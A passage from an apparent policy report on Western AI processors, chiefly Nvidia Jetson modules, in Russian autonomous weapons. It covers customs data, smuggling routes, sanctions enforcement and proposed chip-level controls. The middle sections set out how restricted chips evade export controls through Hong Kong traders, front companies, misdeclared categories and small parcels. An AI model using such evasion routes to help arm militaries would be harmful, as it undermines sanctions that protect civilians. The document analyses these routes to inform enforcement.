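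Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian autonomous system killing civilians. Both claims concern only Russia, so they are compatible with Ukraine's earlier "Terminator mode" test, which Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) discusses.

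Gizmodo says that Russia has not publicly acknowledged the Zaporizhzhia strike. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the fact-checking site Snopes reviewed the story on 25 November 2026. Snopes found no credible evidence that the reporting was false, but it withheld a rating because it lacked primary evidence, which Jackson explains as confirmation from Russian forces. That confirmation then became even less likely. Two days after the Snopes review, *FSB Russia Classifies Data on Foreign Components in Russian Weapons* (Militarnyi, 2026) reported that Russia's security service had added data on foreign components to the military information it restricts.

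Requiring Russian confirmation also sets a high bar, since armies seldom admit to killing civilians with experimental weapons. Further wreckage may be better evidence. Ukraine says Russia has been testing these drones at Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and before the July strike investigators had already found others with a camera, a minicomputer and no antenna. If different laboratories found the same target list on several modules, the case would be strong even without Russian confirmation.

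### What the database counts

The War & Sanctions portal collects many of these finds. Jackson, an American lawyer who writes a newsletter, reports that on 13 November 2026 it held 6,377 component records and 214 weapon entries, or about 30 components per weapon. A search for Nvidia as manufacturer returned nine records, roughly one in 700. These records covered Zala reconnaissance drones, the Zala T-20, the Lancet, the V2U, the Shahed, a drone called the Klyn and the S-71M. The totals are from Jackson's reading of the portal that day, and the portal grows with every update.

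Each record in the portal describes a kind of component in a kind of weapon, however many copies of the weapon exist, so the nine records are not a count of Nvidia modules. Beskrestnov estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 V2Us a day, which would be 900 to 1,500 a month. If each had a Jetson, one record could still cover all of them.

The records also don't show what share of weapons have such a processor, because they list finds without the number of weapons of each type that investigators searched. The database would look the same whether investigators had found a Jetson in five of 500 Shaheds, which is 1 percent, or in five of ten, which is half.

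Lists of finds are also incomplete. Jackson's list of weapons with Nvidia records does not include the Molniya, though reporters photographed two of its modules. Many entries have little detail. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *UAV "Lancet"* records a single Texas Instruments chip, from the Lancet's rangefinder and warhead control unit, and gives no production date. It lists the part number as SN65VND232, probably a typo for SN65HVD232, a common chip that lets electronic units exchange messages. A database search for the correct number could miss the record.

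Even a complete count of the wreckage would be a biased sample of the weapons Russia fires. A drone that hits its target usually destroys its own electronics, so intact modules tend to come from drones that crashed, failed to explode or were intercepted. This may make the software look worse than it is. Investigators also take more interest in a new weapon than in another Shahed, which makes novel parts seem more common than they are.

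Ukraine has its own reasons for choosing what to publish. The announcement about the S-71M, for example, concludes that the find shows the need for stronger sanctions. An American processor in a missile supports that case better than an unbranded one, so Western parts probably receive more publicity than others, and a drone that ran its detector on an obscure Chinese chip might receive none. The published photographs and markings may still be genuine, and outsiders can check them, as Nvidia did for the Molniya.

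### American and Chinese parts

Most of the foreign parts listed in several recent Ukrainian disclosures have American names on them. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia's new mini cruise missile is packed with American technology*, reports that 52 of the 93 foreign components in a new Russian missile (56 percent) were American. Militarnyi's *28 out of 37 Parts Made in USA* (2026) reports that 28 of 37 parts (76 percent) were American in the Kometa, an antenna system that protects satellite navigation from jamming.

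The parts labelled "Made in USA" were probably not all made there. The portal's records list the country where the manufacturer has its headquarters, and chip companies often manufacture elsewhere. Nvidia is American, but Samsung makes the Jetson's chip, and a government buyer noted in a post on Nvidia's forum, *Jetson AGX Orin 64GB Developer Kit Country of Origin (COO)*, that the kit's official country of origin was China. A "Made in China" label on a recovered kit would therefore not show who sold it to Russia.

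Most of the V2U's parts are Chinese, including the motor, satellite navigation module, storage drive, rangefinder and power electronics. The main exceptions are the Jetson, a Japanese camera sensor from Sony, a relay from the Irish company TE Connectivity and a wireless card from the American company Intel. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (2025) concluded from such finds that Russian developers increasingly relied on Chinese components to add AI to their drones.

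This may well be right, but the published shares cannot confirm it because they come from different weapons. A shift over time would show most clearly in the same weapon built in different years. Cheap electric drones probably contain more Chinese parts than missiles do in any year, because China dominates the market for small motors and batteries. If Russia builds more of these drones, the Chinese share of all its components will rise even if no designer replaces an American part with a Chinese one.

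Counting parts also gives each the same weight. Most of the V2U's components are Chinese, but its detector runs on an American-designed module. Replacing that module with a Chinese one would change the count by only one, yet for a regulator interested in autonomy, it would matter more than the origin of all the motors and relays.

Ukrainian authorities also say that about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China, The Insider reports. The figure covers components shipped through China wherever they were made, so it includes an American chip that a Russian buyer orders from a dealer in Shenzhen.

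## How restricted processors reach Russia

A Jetson module found in missile wreckage shows that the module reached Russia, but rarely who sold it or how many others came the same way. Customs records provide some of that information. They are good evidence that Western chips still reach Russia, mostly through Hong Kong and mainland China, but they don't reliably show how many. Hardly any public figures separate the small processors in drones from the chips in laptops and washing machines.

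### What customs records contain and omit

Researchers use two kinds of record. Most governments publish monthly totals of their exports by product code and destination, and the United Nations collects these in its Comtrade database. Russia stopped publishing its own in 2022, so researchers reconstruct its imports from what other countries report selling to it. The second kind is the declaration that a Russian importer files for each shipment. It can include the sender, buyer, brand, weight and price, and researchers obtain copies through unofficial channels.

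*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), the first report in a quarterly series from the KSE Institute in Kyiv, describes gaps in both exporters' trade statistics and the unofficial copies of Russian declarations. The United Arab Emirates supplied about 5 percent of Russia's high-priority imports in 2023 but reports no trade data by product. China and Hong Kong seem to report smaller sales than the Russian declarations show. Western exports to Hong Kong are so large that nobody can identify the part that dealers there resell to Russia. The copies of Russian declarations became incomplete after 2023.

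The customs declarations became much less complete in 2025. The Insider's *Covering their trail* (2025) found about 180 categories of goods, including integrated circuits, with no recorded imports that year. Companies that dealt only in chips disappeared from the customs database, although their tax data showed no sign that they were closing or shrinking. The outlet concluded that Russian customs had stopped storing these entries to shield suppliers from sanctions.

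Importers can also declare processors under the wrong category. Russian customs recorded imports of about 37,000 Intel and AMD processors in 2024, down from 537,000 the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD imports in Russia fell by up to 95%*. But Notebookcheck reports that one Russian computer maker, Rikor, said it had bought more than 120,000 processors in 2024, over three times the customs total for the whole country. Industry executives explained that importers often declare processors under broader product categories. A Jetson module is a small board with several chips on it, so an importer could easily declare it as a computer or a computer part. A search of customs records for integrated circuits would then miss it.

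Customs checks can also miss processors sent in small parcels. Low-value packages from China pass through simplified customs procedures, and SCEEUS's *China remains central to sustaining Russia's economy and war effort in 2025* reports that these shipments more than tripled in 2025. Most surely contain ordinary goods such as clothes and phone cases, but an Orin NX module is smaller than a playing card and would fit in any of them.

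### The shipment studies

The most specific public figures on Nvidia goods come from a July 2024 Reuters investigation, which used customs data from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade. Between August and December 2023, more than 200 companies registered in Hong Kong shipped nearly $2 billion of goods to Russian buyers, including $750 million of goods on the Common High Priority List. Hong Kong senders also shipped $17.6 million of Nvidia goods, including Jetson TX2 modules, the type used in the Lancet.

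Two of the Nvidia shipments, worth $1.58 million and $1.21 million, went to a Moscow company called Lotos from a sender whose address was a secretarial office in central Hong Kong. Nvidia told Reuters, as it later told The New York Times about the Molniya modules, that "we cannot track products after they are sold", and added that used Jetsons were available through many second-hand channels. It gave no details about the deliveries to Lotos. Its explanation is reasonable for a few used modules but less so for a shipment worth over a million dollars, because somebody had to buy those goods in bulk.

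The New York Times studied a longer period, examining nearly 800,000 shipments of restricted goods between 2022 and 2024. Tom's Hardware summarises the study in *$4 billion in restricted US chips flowed to Russia*. More than 6,000 companies sent the goods, which were worth almost $4 billion. The three companies registered at one Hong Kong address sent $15 million of this, less than half a percent, though the Tom's Hardware headline attributes the whole sum to that address.

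The average shipment in this study was worth about $5,000, enough for eight Orin NX modules at the launch price. A customs officer looking for modules would have to find very small batches among hundreds of thousands of shipments.

The totals from these studies can't be added because they cover overlapping periods and count different goods. S&P Global (2024) put Russia's imports of high-priority goods at $1.44 billion in the three months to July 2024. The New York Times figure for three years is less than three times that, so the newspaper must have counted a narrower set of goods or found only part of the trade.

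### Resellers, trading companies and finished boards

Published investigations describe a similar route for most goods. A manufacturer sells lawfully to a distributor or an electronics assembler, the goods change hands one or more times, and a trading company in Hong Kong or mainland China ships them to a Russian importer. Hong Kong's government enforces UN sanctions but not those of individual countries, so the last sale is usually legal where it takes place.

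Many of these traders are new. StateWatch's *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) found that 38 percent of the suppliers it examined in the city had started up after the invasion. Citizens of Russia or other former Soviet states had founded more than 20 percent. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* (Kossek and Stewart, 2024) reports that Russian buyers also set up new front companies soon after a government sanctions the old ones.

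Older businesses also take part. *In Plain Sight*, a RUSI investigation by Byrne and Karlovskyi, found that Compel, a leading Russian distributor of microelectronics, had imported large volumes of Western parts through Germany and Hong Kong since the invasion. ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Woeroon, a trading company, was a key intermediary for goods worth nearly $28 million between 2022 and 2024. No government had sanctioned it when the article appeared. The underlying study, by the advocacy group Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation, also found traders who sold Western technology made at factories in Asia or North Africa. These goods never cross a European border, so European customs officers cannot stop them.

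Chinese manufacturers can also buy chips or modules and build them into other products. The Leetop board in the V2U is a Chinese product that accepts an American module, and a customer who orders the two together buys from a Chinese supplier. Nvidia's distributor may know only that it sold the module to an industrial customer in Shenzhen.

According to Kossek and Stewart, Chinese-branded chips had not replaced Western ones by 2023, when Chinese brands made up less than 10 percent of Russia's integrated circuit imports. The second KSE report, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), found in later data that Hong Kong, not mainland China, had replaced the sanctioning countries as the supplier of processors and controllers. Hong Kong mostly re-exports chips, so Risinger and Hilgenstock think Western products may still make up most of this trade.

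### Whether the controls reduced the supply

The UN data and the Russian declarations differ most on integrated circuits, which form Tier 1 of the high-priority list. Kossek and Stewart found that Russia's imports of these chips in 2022 and 2023 were a third to a half of their earlier level in the UN data. The Russian declarations show an increase, from $50–150 million a month before the invasion to about $200 million in mid-2023, with peaks near $300 million.

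KSE's first two reports used the exporting countries' figures and concluded that the controls had greatly reduced Russia's access to critical goods. The third, in October, compared those figures with individual declarations and reached a less favourable conclusion about the controls. KSE Institute's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026) summarises the third report.

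| Study | Records | Goods | Imports compared with before the invasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risinger and colleagues | Exporters' totals | All high-priority goods | Down by more than half for an extended period |
| Kossek and Stewart | Exporters' totals | Integrated circuits, 2022–2023 | Down by half to two-thirds |
| Kossek and Stewart | Russian declarations | Integrated circuits, 2023 | Up |
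| KSE Institute | Both combined | All high-priority goods, 2023 | Possibly equal or higher |
| KSE Institute | Both combined | Integrated circuits | Consistently higher |

The combined estimate exceeds the official one by $5–6 billion for Hong Kong and $6–7 billion for mainland China, where nearly all of the difference is in microelectronics.

The higher estimate seems more credible for chips. A Hong Kong trader who reports a sale to Russia risks sanctions, while a Russian importer has less reason to invent a purchase. Importers sometimes overstate prices to move money abroad, but this is unlikely to have added billions of dollars to one tier of goods and very little to the others.

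Sales seem to have fallen in 2024. A US Commerce Department official told Reuters that between January and May, shipments of high-priority goods to Russia fell 28 percent through Hong Kong and 19 percent through mainland China (The Japan Times, 2024). The official credited enforcement and talks with manufacturers but would not share the full data. S&P Global's total for the three months to July was 21.7 percent below the previous year's, and KSE's combined estimate also fell in 2024.

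A drop in imports along one route can partly reflect a shift to another. Kossek and Stewart found customs data showing that imports from Hong Kong fell steeply starting in March 2023, while imports from Malaysia, Taiwan, Vietnam and other places rose. When they sorted the same shipments by the supplier's location, they found that companies in Hong Kong still supplied almost all of them.

India is the best example of pressure on a single route. Its monthly sales to Russia of certain electronics, including navigation equipment and digital cameras, rose from at most $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, according to Risinger and colleagues. That July, the US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks that they could face sanctions for handling payments for such sales. By September, sales had dropped to $7 million. Given the timing, the threat probably worked, though the goods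 may have reached Russia by another route.

### Prices and delays

Values alone do not show how many chips Russia received, because prices also rose. A Bank of Finland study found that Chinese prices for export-controlled goods sold to Russia increased by 87 percent on average between 2021 and 2024, while prices for similar goods sold elsewhere increased by 9 percent, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Fortune (2025) gives the study's example of ball bearings. The value of Chinese exports to Russia rose 76 percent while the quantity fell 13 percent, so the price of each bearing changed by a factor of

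1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.

Someone who looked only at the values would have thought that Russia was getting more bearings, when it was getting fewer and paying double.

Chips may follow a milder version of this pattern. The declared value of Russia's chip imports rose while their total weight fell slightly, which Kossek and Stewart take as a sign of higher prices. It could also mean that Russia bought more expensive types of chip, since a powerful processor can weigh as little as a cheap one.

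Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate that the premium Russia pays for high-priority goods from mainland China reached about 300 percent in 2025, meaning that it paid four times as much as China's other customers. For goods from all countries, the premium over world prices was below 50 percent for most of the war. The premium on mainland Chinese goods was smallest in the two tiers that include integrated circuits and wireless equipment. Russia also gets many of its processors from Hong Kong, which the mainland figure does not cover, so a buyer of Jetsons may well pay much less than four times the normal price.

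Even at four times the price, an Orin NX would cost about $2,400. The extra $1,800 would add little to the cost of a cruise missile. On a cheap drone such as the Molniya, the module could cost more than the rest of the aircraft, so high prices might limit how many drones get one. Builders would also have more reason to use a weaker processor, which is often good enough, judging by the bench tests.

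SAB, one of Latvia's intelligence agencies, estimates that Russia has lost about $130 billion since the invasion by paying more for sanctioned Western goods (SAB 2026). The estimate covers everything from machine tools to spare parts, and SAB does not say how much of the money went on processors. Even when every shipment arrives, the markups leave Russia with less to spend on other things.

There is little direct evidence on how long parts take to reach Russian weapons. The S-71M's module was made seventeen months before Ukraine announced finding it, so resale, shipping, assembly, storage and investigation together took at most that long. IO+'s *European tech supply chain loopholes are powering Russian drones* (2026) describes an Austrian motion sensor that investigators recovered from a Russian drone. It was made in 2024 and sent to a Hong Kong company in July of that year. Neither case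 suggests that Russian builders have to use parts several years out of date.

Whether the controls worked also depends on how much Russia would have bought without them. Its arms industry expanded greatly after 2022, so its demand for chips must have grown. Imports at the pre-war level would therefore still fall short of demand, though nobody has measured by how much. The safest conclusion is that the controls made microelectronics more expensive and less convenient to obtain, without cutting imports below their pre-war level.

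There is less evidence for 2026. China's goods exports to Russia grew by more than 20 percent in the first half of the year, according to the Bank of Finland's BOFIT (2026), but this figure includes all civilian trade. *Russia considers reinstating parallel imports of Samsung, SK Hynix products* (Chen, 2026) reports a Russian shortage of memory and storage devices for data centers. Memory is scarce worldwide, so the sanctions are only part of the cause.

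### How many modules $17.6 million could buy

Reuters counted $17.6 million worth of Nvidia goods over five months. That sum covers all Nvidia products, including graphics cards and data center hardware, and the share spent on Jetsons is unknown. Dividing the whole sum by the price of a module therefore gives an upper limit on the number of Jetsons in these shipments. The table uses the prices from the earlier comparison of processors and, for a pessimistic case, four times those prices.

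| Module | Price | Maximum number for $17.6 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jetson Orin Nano kit | $249 | 70,700 |
| Jetson Orin Nano kit at four times the price | $996 | 17,700 |
| Jetson Orin NX | $600 | 29,300 |
| Jetson Orin NX at four times the price | $2,400 | 7,300 |

Beskrestnov's estimate of 30 to 50 V2Us a day would mean 4,500 to 7,500 over five months. Orin NX modules for 7,500 drones would cost $4.5 million at the normal price, about a quarter of the Nvidia sum. If a twentieth of the sum went on these modules, it would buy about 1,500, enough for 20 to 33 percent of the V2Us.

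Russia launched more than 4,600 Shaheds in the first month and a half of 2026, according to IO+. At that rate, it would launch about 15,000 in five months, and Orin Nano kits for all of them would cost $3.8 million at the normal price.

Controls on Jetsons might, however, limit autonomy on small quadcopters, the cheapest mass-produced drones, at least until builders switched to a $70 accelerator. If Russia built as many of these as Ukraine did in 2024, about two million a year, it would make some 830,000 in five months. Spending the entire $17.6 million on Orin NX modules would equip only 3.5 percent of them, and equipping them all would cost about $500 million.

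These comparisons mix shipments from 2023 with drones from 2025 and 2026, so they can only indicate scale. Shipments through other countries, in parcels or under misleading descriptions would raise the true limit. Even a flow of modules that is small by the standards of this trade is large compared with the number of drones known to carry them.

### Smuggled data center chips

Smugglers also move the powerful chips that compute rules were designed to control. C4ADS (2026) used Chinese procurement records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 of them, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

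C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, because they include only chips named in the available documents. Its report also describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported a total of $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and whose owners may have ties to China. C4ADS does not claim that all of this hardware went to China.

American prosecutors allege much larger schemes. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. In a Florida case, prosecutors say that two men sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through a fake property company, and that police stopped two further attempts.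 Three other people allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million by naming false customers in Thailand. A supplier's compliance checks stopped that purchase, and a second order for 500 servers also failed.

The failed orders show why data center chips are easier to control. A training run spreads one calculation over many chips, which have to exchange results constantly over fast connections, so the owner needs them in one place. That takes orders large enough to prompt questions from a compliance officer, and a building with a lot of power and cooling. Nvidia also says it does not service or support diverted systems, which matters for a machine that has to run for years.

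At full speed, the 400 A100s in the Florida case would perform 400 × 1.9 × 10²⁰ = 7.6 × 10²² operations a week. They would take about 130 weeks, or two and a half years, to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and longer in practice because real training runs never keep chips fully busy. A shipment of 400 chips is therefore enough for a useful research computer but far short of what the largest training runs require.

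Four hundred Jetsons, by contrast, can go into 400 drones. Each module works without the others, so a hundred dealers can each send four. Copying the software to every drone costs almost nothing.

A drone usually destroys the smuggled chip it carries. An A100 in a Chinese university can run for years, while a module in a V2U may last for one flight. Russia therefore needs a continuous supply, and an interruption of a few months would reduce the number of AI drones once its stocks ran out. Enforcement that repeatedly interrupts supply could be worthwhile even if it never stops the smuggling completely.

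The two trades may also be merging. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, a November 2026 analysis by a commercial data firm, identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. One says it gets the chips from Malaysia. These advertisements suggest that the network that supplies ordinary parts could also handle more valuable ones, though they don't prove that any chips were delivered.

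### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Companies that break American export controls now face larger penalties. Gerut reports that in the year to May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology smuggled to China. The largest was a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, which had sent chip-making equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. Cadence Design Systems agreed to pay $95 million over chip design technology. The administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, which would double the export control workforce.

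None of these large cases concerns drone modules for Russia. A lawyer who handles export cases told Gerut that anything connected with China is the top priority. That priority also makes financial sense, since investigators can recover far more from one large equipment maker than from a trading company with a rented address. In November 2026 the bureau introduced new licence requirements for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, WireScreen reports. The rule covers remote access to advanced chips, so it is unlikely to affect many Jetsons.

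Sanctions lists are the main tool against traders who supply Russia, and they work slowly. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* studied chip shipments from May 2022 to the end of 2023 and found that only two Russian importers had stopped buying restricted goods after the United States sanctioned them. Another six imported more than $65 million worth of chips before the US listed them in 2024. Listing still has some effect. Kharon, a commercial data firm, found that the drone electronics supplier SMT-Aylogik traded less after the US sanctioned it in 2023, though it kept buying Western components through a smaller group of Asian partners.

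The EU adopted two more packages of sanctions in 2026. The April package covered Russia's arms industry, trade, energy and finance, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Economy's *Sanctions monitoring report April 2026* (2026). The ministry's *Sanctions monitoring report July 2026* (2026) records that the July package concentrated on oil, gas, banks and tankers. That month, Britain also listed 19 more people and organisations, and the US Senate passed a bill for tougher sanctions on Russia and Iran. KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026) finds that the year's measures made progress against circumvention but left the overall system of sanctions largely unchanged.

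The Hong Kong researchers whose work ICIJ describes recommend sanctioning the people behind trading companies, because a company is easy to replace. They also want Western governments to coordinate their sanctions lists. A trader sanctioned by the United States but not by the European Union can still buy from European distributors.

How far a manufacturer's duties extend after the first sale is harder to settle. Infineon, a German chip maker whose parts appear in Russian weapons, told ICIJ that monitoring a product's resale throughout its life was "extremely challenging". Investigators can reply that companies often have warning signs much earlier. A KSE presentation published in June by the Stockholm School of Economics (2026) advises companies to watch their branches in places such as Hong Kong and Turkey, and warns that authorities may treat an ignored warning sign as an aggravating factor.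 IISS's *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025) credits the high-priority list with improving checks by companies and governments, and recommends making distributors more accountable.

European law is also unclear about subsidiaries. Panov (2026), in *Down the loophole*, identifies 27 European companies whose subsidiaries still supply Russia's arms industry, mostly with machine tools, metalworking equipment and lubricants, and blames vague legal wording and weak oversight. Processors are not the main product in that trade, but a legal duty that is unclear for large machine tools will be no clearer for small processor modules.

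Ukrainian victims of Russian strikes are suing Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser Electronics in a Texas court. They argue that the companies breached a duty by allowing their components to reach Russian weapons makers. The companies asked the judge to dismiss the case, saying they had not made the sales themselves, and the court was due to hear arguments in May 2026. A ruling for the plaintiffs would give chip makers a strong financial reason to investigate their distributors. It would have less effect on the trade in second-hand modules, whose last lawful owner may be a student who sold an old robotics kit online.

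## Controlling processors, factories, sensors and other parts

Russian drone builders still get Jetson modules despite a near-total export ban, but a drone also needs a camera, a motor, a battery and some way to navigate. A government could try to restrict any of these parts, or the factories that make the chips. A restriction is most likely to work if few companies make the part, the substitutes are poor, diverted shipments are easy to notice and it would harm few civilian buyers.

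### Checking buyers and tracing modules

A distributor of embedded processors can start by asking who the buyer is. A company that orders 1,000 modules should have a product to put them in and somewhere to build it, and the distributor can verify both. A student who orders one module has neither, and a thorough check would cost more than the distributor earns on the sale.

For consumer graphics chips, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests asking distributors at random to document that a sample of their chips went to ordinary consumers. The same could work for robot modules. If auditors pick each module with probability *p*, and a trader has diverted *n* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one diverted module is

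1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If auditors checked one module in every thousand at random, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching a trader who diverted 1,000 modules, but only a 33 percent chance of catching one who diverted 400. Checking one in every hundred would raise the chance of catching the smaller trader to 98 percent. But if a hundred dealers had each diverted four modules, each successful audit would expose only one dealer. Random audits would therefore work best against bulk sales, such as the two shipments to Lotos in Moscow worth over $1 million each.

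If distributors had to record who bought each module from them, investigators could use a serial number from a wreck to trace the module past its first buyer. Keeping such records for bulk orders would cost little and would give distributors a reason to care where their modules end up.

A trace can easily go wrong, as reports on the S-71M missile's module show. The Insider reports that the module was manufactured in March 2025, but HotHardware reports that its processor was packaged in October 2025. These dates can't both be right, because the processor has to exist before the module. A date code of 2510, meaning the tenth week of 2025, would explain the confusion, because it can be misread as October 2025. Investigators who started from the wrong month might trace the part to the wrong distributor.

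Nvidia has promised to act on violations but has not said how it would find them. After Ukraine examined the MS001 Shahed in 2025, the company told Tom's Hardware that if any Jetson distributor broke US export controls, Nvidia would "cut off their supply". After the S-71M discovery in 2026, it promised only "appropriate action".

### Chips that check a licence or a location

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions built into a chip that limit, locate or report its use. One kind requires a digital licence, a message signed by the issuer that allows a particular chip to run for a certain time or number of operations. A small circuit on the chip checks the signature and counts down the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence.

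*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design that spreads this job over thousands of small blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million transistors. That is 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100 and 2.4 percent of the about 17 billion on the Orin chip inside a Jetson, so space on the chip is not the main obstacle.

Another kind of mechanism checks location. A server at a known address sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the server must satisfy

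*d* ≤ *ct* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 20 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 3,000 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Hong Kong that quickly cannot be in Moscow, about 7,000 kilometres away. Network delays make the estimate coarse, but it can still reveal that a chip has left the region to which its maker sold it.

Few of these controls are ready to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative. Identity checks on buyers of cloud computing need engineering work but no new research. On-chip metering, which counts a chip's operations, still lacks working prototypes. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough new chips to replace old ones. If the companies began in January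 2027, the process would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Proposals of this kind focus on data center chips because the goal is to govern the most powerful AI models and because inspectors can visit data centers. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, governments could probably exempt consumer chips. Malicious users would still have small amounts of computing, but people already own so many consumer chips that recalling them would be impractical, and restricting only new ones would achieve little.

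Expiring licences are also harder to use on a Jetson than on a data center chip, which stays connected to a network and can renew its licence every day. A module in a farm robot or on a ship may be offline for weeks, so its licence would have to last at least that long. An attack drone needs its processor for a single flight, usually of a few hours at most. Any expiry period that civilian customers would accept is therefore far too long to stop a weapon.

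A module's low price also leaves little money for security. A maker that budgeted 5 percent of the price for protection and inspection would have $1,500 for a $30,000 data center chip and about $12 for a $249 Jetson kit.

Resale is even harder to handle. A licence system can identify a module but cannot verify that its holder is the person who bought it. Makers could require each new owner to register, but this would burden every student who buys a used robotics kit.

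One-time activation seems the most practical of these functions for a cheap module. The maker would unlock each module when a distributor reported its sale to a named buyer. Stolen or unreported stock would be useless, and the maker could trace serial numbers found in wreckage to the first buyers. Activation would not control later resale by those buyers.

The makers of finished drones have more control than the makers of modules, because a drone usually contains a satellite receiver and runs the maker's own software. Fortune (2022) reported that DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the civilian drone market, offered that year to ground all its drones in Ukraine. It would have used geofencing, which stops drones from flying inside a mapped area. This would have grounded Ukraine's DJI drones along with Russia's, because both armies were in the same area.

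States could also use hardware-enabled mechanisms to reassure each other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes hypothetical military drones that could prove to another government that they require human approval. Engineers would first have to turn that requirement into a rule that a chip can test, and find a way to demonstrate compliance without revealing other details of the weapon. This would help only if both governments wanted the check.

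### Factories and the 30-billion-transistor exemption

Advanced chip factories are much easier to monitor than modules. About half a dozen companies can make processors at the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer, and each knows who designed the chips it makes. After TSMC-made chips were found in AI processors from the Chinese company Huawei, the US Commerce Department used manufacturers' knowledge of who designed their chips to reverse the burden of proof in January 2025.

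Under the text in the eCFR, a factory that exports a chip of the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or any chip with non-planar transistors, must presume that the chip falls into the upper tier of 3A090 and is meant for data centers. The presumption also applies to packaging companies, which enclose finished chips and connect them to their contacts, but not to anyone else, such as a distributor who ships Jetsons.

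A factory or packaging company can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- An approved or authorised designer attests that the chip's performance is below the control lines.
- The factory packages the chip itself, outside China, Macau and other listed countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company makes the same attestation about the transistors.

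The transistor limit is higher for chips without high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that data center processors use. It rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no separate figure for 2028.

The presumption applies at first to the Orin chip, which Samsung makes on an 8-nanometre process. Nvidia is an approved designer and can remove the presumption with a datasheet. Orin would also qualify by its transistor count, which Nvidia gave as 17 billion when it announced the chip in 2019. The rule even allows a cruder estimate, in which the factory multiplies the chip's area by the greatest density its process can achieve. For Orin, with an area of roughly 455 square millimetres and a maximum density of about 61 million transistors per square millimetre, the result is

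455 × 61 million ≈ 28 billion.

This overstates the real number by more than half but is still below the limit. A limit low enough to cover Orin, which has 17 billion transistors, would also cover the main chip of the iPhone 15 Pro, which has 19 billion.

The exemption matters more for Orin's competitors. A designer with its headquarters or parent company in China cannot use the first route, but it can use the other two. It can therefore still order an Orin-sized chip from TSMC or Samsung if an approved company packages it and no other sanction applies. The presumption was written for chips that train large models, and it leaves embedded chips available.

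The rule could help officials learn a good deal about who designs robot processors. To count as authorised, a designer must give the factory certain information, which the factory reports to the Commerce Department. After 31 December 2026 the designer must also have applied for approval, and its temporary status ends 180 days after it applies. Officials would still learn nothing about who buys the finished modules, because the factory never deals with those customers.

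### Chinese processors as substitutes

Judging by advertised speed, a Chinese equivalent of the Jetson Orin NX already existed when Simmons-Edler and colleagues predicted one in 2024. The table compares several Chinese designs with the Jetsons by their makers' ratings for 8-bit operations, using the dense rates for Nvidia's modules. Makers may count operations differently, so small differences mean little.

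| Processor | Designer's main market | TOPS | Approximate TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rockchip RK3588 | Tablets, cameras, hobbyist boards | 6 | 48 |
| Huawei Ascend 310 | Cameras and small servers | 16 | 128 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | Robots | 20 | 160 |
| Sophgo BM1684X | Video analysis | 32 | 256 |
| Jetson Orin NX | Robots | 50 | 400 |
| Horizon Journey 5 | Cars | 128 | 1,024 |

Every Chinese chip in the table except Rockchip's is rated above the 13-TOPS Hailo accelerator, which was fast enough for a small detector. Rockchip's rating falls between those of the Hailo and the slower Google Coral, so all the Chinese chips are roughly in the range that a simple detector needs.

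The Journey 5 has a higher rating than the Orin NX, but Horizon designed it for cars, which have more space and power than drones. It is also only partly a Chinese product, because TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan, as it did the Ascend 310. If sanctions cut off the chips' Chinese designers from TSMC, they would depend on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose advanced production lines also have to supply phones and data centers.

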